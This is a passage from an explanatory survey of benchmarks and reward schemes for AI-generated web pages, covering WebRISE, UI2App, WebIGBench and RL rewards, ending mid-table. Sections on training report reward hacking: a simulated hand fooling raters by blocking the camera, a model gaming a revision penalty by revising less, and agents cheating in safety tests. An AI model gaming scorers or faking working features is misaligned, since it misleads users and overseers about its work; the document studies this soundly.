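score = n / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

An item with zero points counts as if it had one, since the formula can't divide by zero. Suppose the basket's function checklist has five items worth 10 points each, and variant C gets full marks for three and zero for two. Its ordinary average would be 0.60, but its harmonic mean is 5 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 10 + 10), or 0.22. An odd side effect of the rule for zeros is that failing an item worth only one point would earn full marks.

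Lei and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human scores on 200 samples. For website generation, the correlation was 0.93 with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, 0.88 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.76 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Judging one task with Opus cost $4.66 on average, about four and a half times as much as with Haiku. A judge that is consistently too generous can still have a high correlation, because correlation measures only whether the scores rise and fall together.

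Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the models under test, and it finished first with 67.4 points overall, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 66.7. In most cases, the judge's rankings of the models differed from people's by no more than one place, but a one-place difference is enough to reverse the order of these two.

### Contracts over states and transitions

The methods so far test a list of separate operations. *WebRISE* instead uses an Interaction Contract Graph, which describes the states a page should have and the transitions between them. Each transition consists of a starting state, a goal for a browsing agent, a target state and the evidence that the page has reached it. The benchmark has 442 tasks with 5,495 transitions.

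The contracts also cover behaviour that users expect without asking for it. Of the 5,271 requirements, 2,276 appear in the requests and 2,995 are implied, such as updating the item count after a deletion. A small contract for the basket could have three transitions:

| Transition | Starting state | Goal for the agent | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two mugs, total 16.00 | Change the quantity to 3 | Quantity 3, total 24.00 |
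| 2 | Three mugs, total 24.00 | Reload the page | Quantity and total unchanged |
| 3 | Two mugs, total 16.00 | Remove the product | Basket no longer visible |

*WebRISE*'s algorithm handles each transition as follows:

1. **Restore the starting state.** The evaluator repeats the actions that led to this state in an earlier successful test. The first transition starts from the opening screen, so there is nothing to repeat. If the evaluator can't restore the state, it records SKIPPED and moves on.
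2. **Record the page before the action.** The evaluator takes a screenshot and checks any preconditions, such as the presence of a product in the basket. An unmet precondition means FAIL.
3. **Act.** The evaluator starts logging changes to the DOM, and the agent tries to change the quantity to 3 within a fixed number of steps. The agent works from a numbered list of the controls currently on the page, so it doesn't need to know their names in the code.
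4. **Record the page after the action.** The evaluator waits for the page to settle, takes a second screenshot and closes the log.
5. **Check the evidence.** A model, GPT-5-mini, checks the DOM log and compares the two screenshots. Some conditions have to hold at the end, such as a total of 24.00. Others only have to hold at some point during the action, such as a loading message that appears and then disappears. Unclear evidence doesn't count as a success.
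6. **Record a verdict.** PASS means that the agent finished and every check succeeded. FAIL means that a check did not succeed, and BLOCKED means that the agent couldn't complete the action. After a PASS, the evaluator saves the agent's actions so that it can return to the new state later.

The reference basket and variant A should pass all three transitions. Variant C fails the first because its total remains at 16.00. The evaluator then skips the second, since no successful test has reached its starting state. The third is marked BLOCKED because the Remove button does nothing, or FAIL if the agent treats its click as a completed action. Transition validity is the share of transitions that pass, so variant C scores 0%. The basket with the hard-coded total passes the first transition but fails the second, because reloading brings back a quantity of 2.

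Before restoring a state, the evaluator has to clear `localStorage`, which holds the basket's quantity. Otherwise the third transition would start with three mugs instead of two.

*WebRISE* reports a real fault like variant C's. When the user unticks the only selected item in a generated shopping cart, the tick disappears, but the total doesn't fall to zero and the checkout button stays active.

To test the evaluator, annotators judged 300 interactions. The evaluator's verdict matched the majority of annotators in 84% of cases, with a kappa of 0.74. Two annotators agreed with each other in 88% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81. The material for each case included the evaluator's verdict, which may have influenced the annotators.

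The contracts still miss some faults. Variant B passes if the agent can find the controls in the squeezed layout, and variant D passes because nobody types a hostile note. The benchmark tests self-contained pages, so its contracts don't cover servers, user accounts or shared databases.

### Planted faults

The most direct way to measure what a scorer misses is to damage a working page and test it again. *WebRISE* planted 25 state faults in pages that had passed its contracts. It compared the contracts with checkpoint scoring in the style of Lu and colleagues, where an agent checks the expected result of each operation:

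| Scorer | What counts as finding the fault | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | At least one transition doesn't pass | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| Checkpoints, broad rule | At least one answer other than YES | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Checkpoints, strict rule | At least one NO | 1 of 25 (4%) |

The difference between the broad and strict rules shows that when the checkpoint agent noticed a problem, it usually answered PARTIAL. A benchmark that gives partial credit would therefore take only a few points off these pages.

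In 13 of the 25 cases, the contract found a fault although the agent had answered YES to every checkpoint. The full overlap under the broad rule follows from these figures:

| | Contract found the fault | Contract missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints found the fault | 3 | 5 |
| Checkpoints missed the fault | 13 | 4 |

Checkpoints found 5 faults that contracts missed, and the two methods together found 21 of the 25. The sample is small. If both methods were equally good at finding faults, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5 among the faults that only one method found would occur by chance about one time in ten. The test also favours contracts, because it includes only state faults, which contracts are designed to catch.

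Most of the 13 faults that only the contracts found involve something other than the result of the latest action. In five cases, an action damaged another part of the page. Editing one saved link, for instance, silently changed the addresses of the others. In four, repeating an action erased earlier records. A prize wheel, for example, kept only the latest prize. Two pages lost unfinished entries when the user moved to another view and came back. A calculator displayed its result before the user pressed the button, and a poll confirmed a vote without adding it to the count.

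The detection rate depends heavily on which faults are chosen. In a separate test with 100 damaged pages, GPT-5-mini detected 95 of the faults and the larger GPT-5.4 detected 97, so 64% is not a general estimate of the share of faults a contract will find.

### Attractive pages that don't work

*WebRISE* scores each page's appearance as well as its behaviour. For example, when requests included a Markdown outline of the layout, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's pages scored 80.8 out of 100 for visual quality, but only 15.5% of their transitions were valid. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower for appearance on the same tasks (73.9), but 54.3% of its transitions were valid.

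Across all 14 models, the correlation between visual quality and transition validity on the Markdown tasks is only 0.13, but it rises to 0.55 after excluding Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an extreme case. Models that write better-looking pages therefore tend to write pages that work better, but the exceptions can be very large.

The type of request matters too:

| Request | Visual quality, average | Valid transitions, average |
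|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.4 | 46.0% |
| Text with a Markdown outline | 77.9 | 50.8% |
| Sketch | 81.4 | 48.8% |
| Screenshot | 72.2 | 53.6% |
| Video of the page in use | 72.6 | 54.8% |

Models scored highest on appearance when given a sketch and highest on behaviour when given a video. The appearance scores are not strictly comparable across input types, because the benchmark compares each page with the input the model received. But the transitions are the same for every input type, and a video shows what happens after a click.

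GPT-5.5 with video had the best result, but about a third of its transitions were still invalid. For both GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, the most common failures were wrong updates and faulty logic. In many of these cases the necessary controls were on the page, so a screenshot taken before anyone used them could look correct.

### Passing without working

A false success message can get past both a weak execution check and a screenshot judge. If the test only leaves a note and looks for a confirmation, the basket that only displays "Note saved" passes. The poll that confirmed votes without counting them got past the checkpoint agent in much the same way. Reloading the page exposes the missing note, but a real shop's page might keep the note in the customer's browser and never send it to the shop. That note would survive a reload, and only a check of the shop's own records, or of the page its staff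 see, would reveal the fault.

Tests that a model writes can contain the model's misunderstandings. To create each task, Zhu and colleagues had a model write a page, then derived both the detailed request and the tests from that page. The expected counts of eight and two products come from one such page. The published task description mentions neither number, so unless the full request does, a sound page with ten products would fail.

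Some generated tests make no sense. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cases in WebDevJudge-Unit. Li and colleagues classified why 223 of them could not succeed and attributed about 8.5% to problems with the case itself. In one case, the tester scrolls through a chat, and the expected result is that the site logs the user out. A page that keeps the user logged in is behaving correctly but fails the test.

The risk is greatest when the same model writes the page and the tests. Suppose a model wrongly assumes that a shop charges delivery once per item instead of once per order. It could build that assumption into both the page and the expected total, and the page would pass. Using a different model for the tests helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake. It is safer to have a person check the expected results against the request. Lu and colleagues had two PhD students review and correct every test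 case that GPT-4o drafted.

Even a careful test can fail a page for a reasonable design choice. If a customer types 0 as the quantity, the reference basket changes it to 1. Another shop might reasonably remove the product instead, but a test based on the reference would reject that. A fairer test would accept either design as long as the basket and the total agree. Implied requirements carry the same risk, because the model that writes the page never sees them. *WebRISE* acknowledges that most of its contributors come from one region, whose conventions affect what its contracts treat as normal.

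## What happens when models are trained on these scores

A false "Note saved" message has a precedent in robotics. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots on human judgments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that showed the better behaviour. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the robot's reward. In OpenAI's account of the work, a simulated hand that had to grasp an object learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

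The evaluators saw the scene from only one camera, much as a screenshot judge may see only one picture of a page. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth, but people were still judging the grasp by how it looked. Lifting the hand and measuring whether the object rose with it would have tested the grasp directly.

### From score to reward

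In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates the attempts, and software adjusts the model so that it produces more attempts like the high-scoring ones. A common method for interface models is GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. The model writes several pages for the same request, and the software gives each page an advantage:

advantage = (page's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

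A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write such a page again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

If three pages score 0.80 and a fourth scores 0.82, the fourth page's advantage is 1.73 and each of the others' is −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the first three had scored 0 and the fourth 1. When a group's pages are nearly equal, a small scoring error can therefore change the model as much as a large difference in quality would. An error that raises all four scores equally has no effect.

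Training also gives a model many chances to find such errors. In *UI2Code^N*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce web pages from screenshots over 400 steps, with 64 requests per step and 16 attempts at each, or about 410,000 attempts in total. A scoring error triggered by one generated page in a thousand would occur about 400 times, and more often once the model started to earn rewards from it, even if the model had no information about how the scorer works. A scorer's agreement with people on ordinary pages is only a rough guide to its reliability as a reward, because training changes the pages it has to score.

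### Text and image-embedding rewards

*Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, March 2026) compared several rewards for turning pictures of charts, tables and vector graphics into code. One reward, TEDS, compares the tree structure and text of a generated table with those of a reference. Another compares DINO embeddings of the rendered result and the original picture.

Both TEDS and DINO can give high scores to outputs with obvious faults. One table scored 0.92 on TEDS although it had wrong headings and numbers. A chart scored above 0.99 on DINO despite errors in its colour scale, bubble positions and vertical axis.

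When Liu and colleagues trained a model to reproduce charts, the text-based and embedding rewards rose quickly and then flattened. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which the score improves but the rendered charts do not. The curves alone are weak evidence, because a reward also flattens when a model has little left to learn. Tests on separate benchmarks are more informative:

| Reward used in training | Charts | Tables | Vector graphics |
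|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.6 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| TEDS | – | 74.8 | – |
| DINO | 76.1 | 65.3 | 86.3 |
| Visual-ERM | 78.0 | 79.5 | 91.6 |

(The starting model is Qwen3-VL-8B for charts and tables, and VinciCoder-8B for vector graphics.)

The DINO reward raised the model's score on charts by 6.5 points but lowered it on tables by 11.5, probably because tables are mostly text and the embedding is insensitive to exact wording. On vector graphics, the model's CLIP score rose slightly, from 92.5 to 92.7, while its SSIM fell from 81.1 to 76.9, so the pictures still generally resembled the originals but matched them less well in detail.

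The TEDS reward rose steadily during training, but the TEDS score on test tables improved by only 0.3 points. On one benchmark, the edit distance from the correct text worsened from 23.2 to 31.6.

Visual-ERM, the proposed alternative, is a multimodal model with 8 billion parameters. It compares the two pictures and lists their differences, with a location, a description and a severity from 1 to 3 for each. To train it, the researchers collected about 340,000 pairs of pictures. Some contained errors that a model had inserted deliberately, and others contained real mistakes by weaker models. GPT-5-mini labelled the differences. The reward for code that renders is:

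reward = 1 + (1 − total severity / highest total severity in the batch)

Code that doesn't render scores zero. If three charts have total severities of 2, 5 and 10, and 10 is the highest in the batch, they score 1.8, 1.5 and 1.0. A wrong number can lower a chart's score as much as a missing panel, although it changes far fewer pixels.

The reward model still misses or invents many differences, and a longer training run might exploit these errors. On 1,335 test pairs, its strict F1 score for finding the right differences was 0.42, compared with 0.05 before this training and 0.41 for Gemini 3 Flash. But its list of differences is useful even without reinforcement learning. Three rounds of revision with Visual-ERM's comments raised the original model's chart score from 69.6 to 77.6. When the model used its own comments instead, its score fell to 65.7.

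### Whether the chart and table results apply to web pages

Liu and colleagues argue that Visual-ERM should extend to interfaces, since errors of layout, colour and text occur there too. They did not test this, and a version they trained only on charts transferred poorly to other images, with an F1 score of 0.40 on charts, 0.17 on tables and 0.11 on vector graphics. Training on all three kinds of image solved that problem, which suggests that a reward model for web pages would need web pages in its training data.

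The weakness of embedding scores seems to carry over to training. When Yang and colleagues used CLIP similarity as the reward, their model reproduced web pages worse than it had before reinforcement learning, on both benchmarks they tried. A reward from a multimodal judge produced a moderate improvement, but a multimodal judge also scored the results, which may have favoured the model trained with one.

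Even a perfect version of Visual-ERM for web pages would compare only pictures, so variant C of the basket, whose button doesn't work, would still earn the full reward.

### A screenshot judge as the reward

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write pages from text requests, with no reference picture. During training, the model can get comments from a judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and then revise the page. The judge receives the request, the code and three screenshots, taken after loading, one second later and two seconds later. The screenshots can show an animation but not what a click does, because nobody operates the page.

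The reward has two factors:

reward = visual score × length factor

The visual score is zero if any screenshot fails. The length factor is 1 for answers under 12,000 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 14,000, so an answer of 13,000 tokens keeps half its reward. This discourages endless repetition, but a model can still pad an answer without penalty if it stays under 12,000 tokens.

The zero rule stops a model from earning rewards for code that looks plausible but doesn't render. It has no effect on pages that render perfectly but don't do anything. During training, the share of valid renders rose from about 40% to about 80%. Li and colleagues credit both the rule and an instruction in every request to write code that a browser could display. They didn't test the two separately, so the rule's contribution to this increase is unknown. On a sample of *ArtifactsBench* tasks, the rule raised the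 model's score from 24.9 to 25.8 out of 100.

Revisions sometimes made a page worse, so the researchers penalized any revision that scored lower than the previous version. The model gamed this safeguard by revising less often. The researchers then replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts a revision only if it scores higher than every earlier version, and allows up to ten more tries if it doesn't.

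The new rule removes the incentive to avoid revising, but it can count a chance increase in score as an improvement. If the judge's scores vary at random and every revision is as good as the first draft, the chance that at least one of ten revisions outscores the draft is 10 in 11, or 91%. Requiring a minimum gain or scoring the winner a second time would reduce this problem, but the rule does neither.

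To see whether the gains went beyond the training judge's preferences, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the finished pages and also ran two benchmarks that use tests. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Visual score | HTML unit tests passed | Web-Bench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.6 | 65.0% | 3.0% |
| Visual reward without revisions | 24.9 | 63.3% | 3.5% |
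| ReLook, no judge available after training | 25.4 | 67.5% | 4.2% |

Training with the visual reward but without revisions raised the visual score and slightly lowered the unit-test result. That drop may be noise, since the same training raised Llama-3.1-8B's unit-test result from 57.5% to 61.8%. The trained models still failed almost all of the long, multi-step projects in Web-Bench.

Human evaluators provide a better check because they ran the pages themselves. They preferred ReLook's page in 50 of 100 tasks and the starting model's in 20, and rated the other 30 equal. The training evidently improved the pages, although the reward did not include testing any buttons.

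### Comparing attempts with one another

Yang and colleagues use pairwise comparisons instead of absolute scores. A comparator looks at the target and two attempts, and decides which attempt is closer. Each attempt that renders earns:

reward = 1 + wins + ½ × ties

With 16 attempts, the reward can reach 16. An attempt that fails to render gets −1. An attempt to revise an existing page gets 0 if it looks worse than that page.

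The comparator is GLM-4.5V, a multimodal model that the researchers trained further on 8,500 comparisons. On 100 test samples, it agreed with people 94% of the time, compared with 62% before this training and 85% for GPT-5. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 88% to 97%.

Counting wins reduces the effect of random errors, because each attempt faces up to 15 others. If the comparator were right 94% of the time regardless of the pair, the best attempt would still win about 14 of its 15 comparisons. A consistent bias, such as one toward heavier fonts, would not average out.

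On the paper's benchmark for revising pages, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 76% to 80% on real pages and from 89% to 94% on synthetic ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores this benchmark and also labelled the comparator's training examples, so part of the gain may come from the model learning Gemini's preferences. Other evidence suggests the model did improve. Four different judges all scored it 6 to 10 points higher on Design2Code after reinforcement learning. In a separate test with 69 editing tasks, people's average rating rose from 4.60 to 4.87 out of 5.

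The researchers also checked whether the model was gaming the reward by using absolute positioning to match the picture, since a visual reward gives no reason to avoid rigid code. The share of elements positioned this way fell slightly, from 0.7% to 0.5%. The pipeline that generates training pages for *ScreenCoder* places the main regions of each page at absolute positions, and its reward does not discourage this. A low share of absolute positioning rules out only this shortcut, and the comparator still never interacts with a page.

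### Adding interaction tests

To reward pages that work, Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *WebUIProof*, combined three scores:

reward = 0.6 × appearance + 0.3 × interaction tests + 0.1 × code measures

A vision model scores the appearance from a screenshot. For the interaction tests, a browsing agent lists the controls on the page, a vision model suggests actions, and the agent carries them out. The test score is the share of actions that succeed. The code measures add small bonuses for signs of a richer program, such as code that responds to events. The reward also includes small penalties and bonuses for other features.

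The researchers then tested the trained models on their own benchmark of 219 tasks, where a separate agent follows about 3,000 prepared tests. Accuracy gives full credit for a complete success, half for a partial one and none for a site that doesn't build. These are the results for ordinary web interfaces:

| Model and reward | Sites that build | Accuracy, all sites | Accuracy, sites that build |
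|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, before reinforcement learning | 43.8% | 26.1% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, appearance only | 58.6% | 38.8% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, full reward | 63.9% | 41.8% | 65% |
| MiMo-7B, before reinforcement learning | 41.3% | 23.8% | 58% |
| MiMo-7B, appearance only | 48.6% | 27.1% | 56% |
| MiMo-7B, full reward | 59.8% | 33.4% | 56% |

The full reward beat the appearance reward for both models, but almost entirely because more sites built. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the two rewards produced about the same accuracy among sites that built. The extra sites may have been harder, which would hide some improvement in behaviour.

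On 3D simulations, where all of Qwen's pages rendered under either reward, the share of complete successes rose from 23.3% with the appearance reward to 27.7% with the full reward. Partial successes fell from 26.4% to 19.3%, so overall accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

Models trained on the appearance score alone produced pages that looked good but worked poorly. Training on the interaction tests alone made more actions succeed, but the pages were visually simple. The testing agent probably contributed to this simplicity because it bases its tests on the controls already on the page. If a shopping basket has no Remove button, the agent doesn't test removing items, so the omission doesn't lower the test score.

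The tests are also easy to satisfy. An action can succeed if the expected text appears or if elements on the page change. A dead Remove button should fail, which is an improvement on rewards that use only the first screenshot. But a basket that shows the false "Note saved" message or updates the total to the wrong amount could pass. A safer reward would base its tests on the request, check the resulting values and reload the page. That would make training slower, when each step already took 15 to 30 minutes.

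The weights determine how much broken behaviour a good appearance can offset. With 0.6 for appearance and 0.3 for tests, a gain of 0.2 in the appearance score makes up for failing another 40% of the tests. The appearance score awards points for visible buttons, charts and filters without checking that they work. When Tsai and colleagues moved weight from appearance to tests, the share of complete successes rose from about 28% to 37%, and more sites built successfully. But the pages' visual scores fell, and the researchers chose the middle setting as a compromise.

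The code measures also have a weakness, because a model could earn the bonus for event handling by writing functions that nothing calls, much as dead code can earn credit on BLEU. Tsai and colleagues don't report this happening.

The benchmark agent's verdicts matched people's on 85 of 100 samples from the trained Qwen model, 86 of 100 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 82 of 100 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If training had taught Qwen to fool the agent on a large scale, agreement on Qwen's pages should have been noticeably lower.

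### How often current agents cheat

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and most of the papers report improvements in the score without searching the output for gaming. Tests of newer agents give some idea of how often models take shortcuts when they can. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, agents cheated at very different rates:

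| Agent's model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated at widely different rates in these tests, even though they come from the same company. The scenarios are not specific to interfaces, so the rates don't show how often these models would fake a working button. They also don't show whether earlier training rewards caused the cheating.

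A low rate of cheating can still matter in training. A model that cheated in 0.8% of attempts would cheat about 3,300 times in a run as large as UI2Code^N's. Each time this fooled the scorer, the model would earn a reward and become more likely to cheat the same way again.

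## Functional faults that a faithful picture hides

A page can mislead a picture-based scorer without any cheating. Variant C of the basket has a fixed total and a Remove button that does nothing, but its first screen looks the same as the reference's. Unless it scores at random, a scorer that receives only that screen has to give both pages the same score, so it either accepts the broken page or rejects the working one. A stronger model or a sharper picture can't solve this, because the picture doesn't show whether the total updates or the button works.

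The number of faulty programs that look correct grows quickly with the number of functions. Suppose the basket should do five things: accept a new quantity, update the total, remove the product, show a note, and keep its contents after a reload. If each can work or fail independently, 2⁵ = 32 programs share the same first screen, and only one of them is fully correct.

A picture can still provide statistical evidence of whether a page works. In *WebRISE*, models that wrote better-looking pages also tended to write pages that worked better, once the most extreme model was left out. A judge could use that tendency to guess, but it would be wrong about the pages that look good and don't work, which are the ones that matter here. More screenshots help only with the actions performed before they are taken. A screenshot taken after a click on Remove distinguishes variant C from the reference but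 gives no information about the note.

### When a fault becomes visible

Some functional faults take more work for a tester to expose than others. The examples below come from UI2App, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, and *GUITAR-Bench*, for which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faults in working applications.

| When the fault shows | Example |
|---|---|
| At once | A tab in a diagram editor reads "undefined" where it should show the number 0 |
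| After an action, on the same screen | Clicking a contact opens the next person's conversation |
| After an action, on a different screen | A new storage bucket appears correctly in the list, but the dashboard's log gives it the wrong name |
| On no screen | The keys of a music synthesizer make no sound |

The synthesizer example comes from UI2App, which gave six models nine screenshots of it. Four models made faithful visual copies that produced no sound, one wrote a project that didn't build, and only Kimi K2.5 made a playable instrument. Even a video of the screen would not have distinguished the silent copies from a working one.

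### UI2App: inferring behaviour from screenshots

UI2App, which Chen and colleagues published in July 2026, measures how well models infer an application's behaviour from screenshots. It has 600 screenshots of 95 open-source web applications, 3 to 14 per application. The model has to reproduce the interface and implement the interactions that the screenshots imply, without being told what any control does. If the project doesn't build, the model receives the error messages and has up to three rounds to repair it.

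The fidelity score pairs blocks of text on the reference and generated pages, much as Si and colleagues do. Each page gets the average of four measures (size, text, position and colour) on a scale from 0 to 100. The score for an application is:

fidelity = average score of matched pages × matched pages / all pages

The interaction score covers seven kinds of interaction: switching something on or off, expanding and collapsing, searching or sorting lists, editing data, checking forms, showing notifications, and keeping state from one page to another. Each interaction also has a level:

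- **Level 1** affects one part of the screen, as when a menu opens.
- **Level 2** changes data that several parts of the page use, as when a filter shortens a list.
- **Level 3** has to survive a move to another page, as the contents of a shopping cart do.

Two front-end engineers decided which kinds of interaction each set of screenshots implies, and at what level. The score adds up the interactions on their list:

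interaction = 100 × Σ (lower of level built and level implied × result) / Σ level implied

The result is 1 if the interaction works, 0.5 if it partly works and 0 if it fails or is missing. Suppose the screenshots of a shop imply a menu at level 1 and a cart at level 3. The menu works and scores 1 × 1 = 1. The model builds the cart only at level 2, so the cart is lost when the page changes. It also only partly works, so it scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. The shop gets 2 of a possible 4, or 50 out of 100.

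An application that doesn't build scores zero on both measures. These are the averages over all 95 applications, followed by the averages over those that built:

| Model | Built | Fidelity, all | Interaction, all | Fidelity, built | Interaction, built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 97.9% | 73.2 | 8.1 | 74.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 71.3 | 36.8 | 71.3 | 36.8 |
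| GPT-5.4 | 83.2% | 58.8 | 6.9 | 70.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 82.1% | 58.5 | 15.3 | 71.3 | 18.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 55.5 | 19.7 | 72.2 | 25.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.6% | 33.2 | 4.6 | 63.0 | 8.7 |

Gemini had the highest fidelity score but came fourth on interaction, with less than a quarter of Claude's score. Most of the variation in fidelity comes from projects that didn't build. When only the projects that built are counted, five of the six models are within about four points of one another on fidelity, while their interaction scores range from 8.3 to 36.8.

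The result held when Chen and colleagues had every model write 45 of the applications three times. Gemini led on fidelity and Claude on interaction in all three rounds. Claude's average lead on interaction was 28 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 21 to 35.

Level 3 interactions were hard for every model. Claude scored 15.8 on them, and the other five scored between 1.8 and 3.5. Administrative tools, which mostly involve editing and filtering data, had the lowest average interaction score of the four types of application (8.6), compared with 26.1 for content sites.

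A low score doesn't prove that a model can't write the missing behaviour. The instructions mention interactions only in general terms, so a model may produce code mainly for the appearance. Whether the cause is inability or vague instructions matters to a developer choosing a prompt, but the application is equally broken in both cases.

### A quiz button and other convincing copies

One UI2App task is a language-learning application whose lesson page shows a question, three possible answers and a CHECK button. All six models drew the page almost identically, but the button behaved differently. In Claude's version, it compares the chosen answer with the correct one, displays the verdict and awards 10 points. In Kimi's version, the button moves on without checking the answer. In the other four, it does nothing.

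A document editor by GPT-5.4 displays a formatting toolbar above what appears to be an empty document, but the document is a fixed box that doesn't accept typing. The fault in the same model's online shop is harder to catch. When a customer adds a shirt to the cart, the counter at the top of the page changes to 1, so screenshots from before and after the click would suggest that the cart works. But the cart page shows an empty cart because it never reads the list of products.

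No model was best at everything. Claude's cart and quiz worked, but its to-do list lost every task on a reload. Of the six to-do lists, only Kimi's saved its tasks.

### What a model can tell from the code

UI2App also provides evidence that it is possible to judge behaviour without running the page. A model, GPT-6 Luna, produced the interaction scores in the table from each application's source code and screenshots, without operating the application.

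Chen and colleagues compared Luna's labels on the subset of 45 tasks with those of people who used the applications. In the 868 cases where Luna and the users both considered an interaction present, they agreed 81.8% of the time on whether it worked, partly worked or failed. Luna's scores ranked the six models in the same order as the human scores, with a correlation of 0.991 and an average error of 1.6 points.

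The 81.8% figure overstates agreement on individual interactions because it excludes cases where only Luna or only the human evaluators marked the interaction as present. The published percentages imply about 207 such cases. If they count as disagreements, agreement falls to about 66%. The ranking was also fairly easy to reproduce, since the human scores ranged from 3.4 to 36.5 and Claude's was nearly twice the next highest. Luna overrated Kimi by 3.8 points, which is more than the gap between some of the weaker models.

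Even so, the result narrows the argument from identical first screens. The argument holds for judging behaviour from the first picture alone, but a judge that also reads the code can easily spot a CHECK button with no function attached. This fits the WebDevJudge results, in which the code helped judges more than the screenshots did. Chen and colleagues didn't test Luna with only one kind of evidence, so it is unknown how much of its accuracy comes from the code.

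Reading code probably works best when behaviour is missing altogether, as it often was in these applications.

### Why interactive pages fail

In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages*, the June 2026 paper that introduced WebIGBench, six models had to rebuild real pages from screenshots taken after each step of a task. A browsing agent then tried to repeat the steps on the rebuilt pages. The paper classified the causes of 959 failed runs, and dead buttons were not the most common.

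| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Element missing, or the agent couldn't find it | 45.4% |
| Blank page, or page didn't load | 7.4% |
| Link or navigation went wrong | 5.8% |
| Pop-up blocked the page | 5.7% |
| Agent repeated itself until it ran out of steps | 4.0% |
| Agent stopped before the last action | 2.9% |
| Control was present but didn't respond | 2.1% |
| Other, including wrong state and layout problems | 26.7% |

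Only 2.1% of the failures match the description of a dead button. A picture would reveal some of the others, such as blank pages and many of the pop-ups. The largest group is ambiguous because it includes both elements the model never wrote, whose absence a screenshot of the right state could reveal, and elements that exist but the agent couldn't locate. Many of the elements in this group, such as search suggestions and drop-down menus, appear only after an action.

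The assigned causes are approximate because a model wrote an explanation of each failure and a program sorted the explanations by keyword. Human reviewers agreed with the program's category in 42 of 50 cases. The 959 runs outnumber the roughly 730 failures that the benchmark's success rates imply, presumably because they include runs that reached the end with some steps missing.

Another WebIGBench experiment shows that behaviour can improve with almost no change in visual similarity. When GPT-5 received a written list of the user's actions along with the screenshots, its task success rose from 31% to 60%, while its CLIP similarity on matching steps went from 0.71 to 0.70. The list helped mainly with missing elements, which caused 46 of GPT-5's failures without it and 15 with it.

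The paper's conclusion that visual and functional quality are independent is too strong. It is based on the finding that longer tasks lowered visual similarity but had no consistent effect on the share of actions completed. Across the six models, the correlation between CLIP similarity and task success is 0.85 in the condition without the list of actions. Excluding Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the best at both, lowers it to about 0.3, so six models are too few to settle the question.

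Testing a single action isn't enough to establish that a page works. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LongWebBench*, gave models screenshots of 129 long web pages and tested their versions on 507 tasks, about four per page. These are the results for the two best models when each page came as a single image:

| Model | Steps that worked | Tasks completed | Pages with every task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
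| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.9% | 59.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.3% | 58.4% | 17.8% |

Small failure rates compound over the steps of a task, as a judge's errors do over a long checklist. At a success rate of 87% per step, a task of four independent steps succeeds 57% of the time. A tester who presses one button will usually see it work, even on a page where several tasks are impossible. An automatic checker judged whether each step succeeded, and it agreed with people 89% of the time.

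### Finding bugs in finished projects

The benchmarks so far check behaviour that somebody listed in advance. A tester of a new application has to work out what to try and what should happen. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (September 2026), Hong, Zhang and colleagues measured how well models do this.

Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 102 web applications from long and demanding requests. People and several models then searched the applications for bugs until neither group found any more. The final list has 190 bugs, and 79 of the 102 applications contain at least one. The applications ran and looked plausible, so most of their faults took some interaction to find.

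One of the projects is a shooting game with a countdown between waves of enemies. If the player pauses during the countdown, the countdown keeps running and the pause screen gets stuck. To find this bug, a tester has to press the Escape key within the few seconds between two waves.

The tested models received the running application and a document describing its features. In the main test, they wrote scripts to operate the browser and saw a screenshot after each step. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at finding bugs, with 42.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 41.6 and GPT-5.5 with 39.4. GPT-5.4 correctly rejected 94% of the faulty projects but scored only 17.6, so it evidently detected that something was wrong much more often than it identified the fault. Several of these models, including Claude Opus 4.7, helped compile the list of bugs, which probably favours them.

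Hong and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7 with two other methods. In one, the model worked only through the screen and a simulated mouse and keyboard. In the other, Claude Code read the source without opening the application.

| Method | Published score | Known bugs found, faulty projects | Reports that matched a known bug, faulty projects | Sound projects rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
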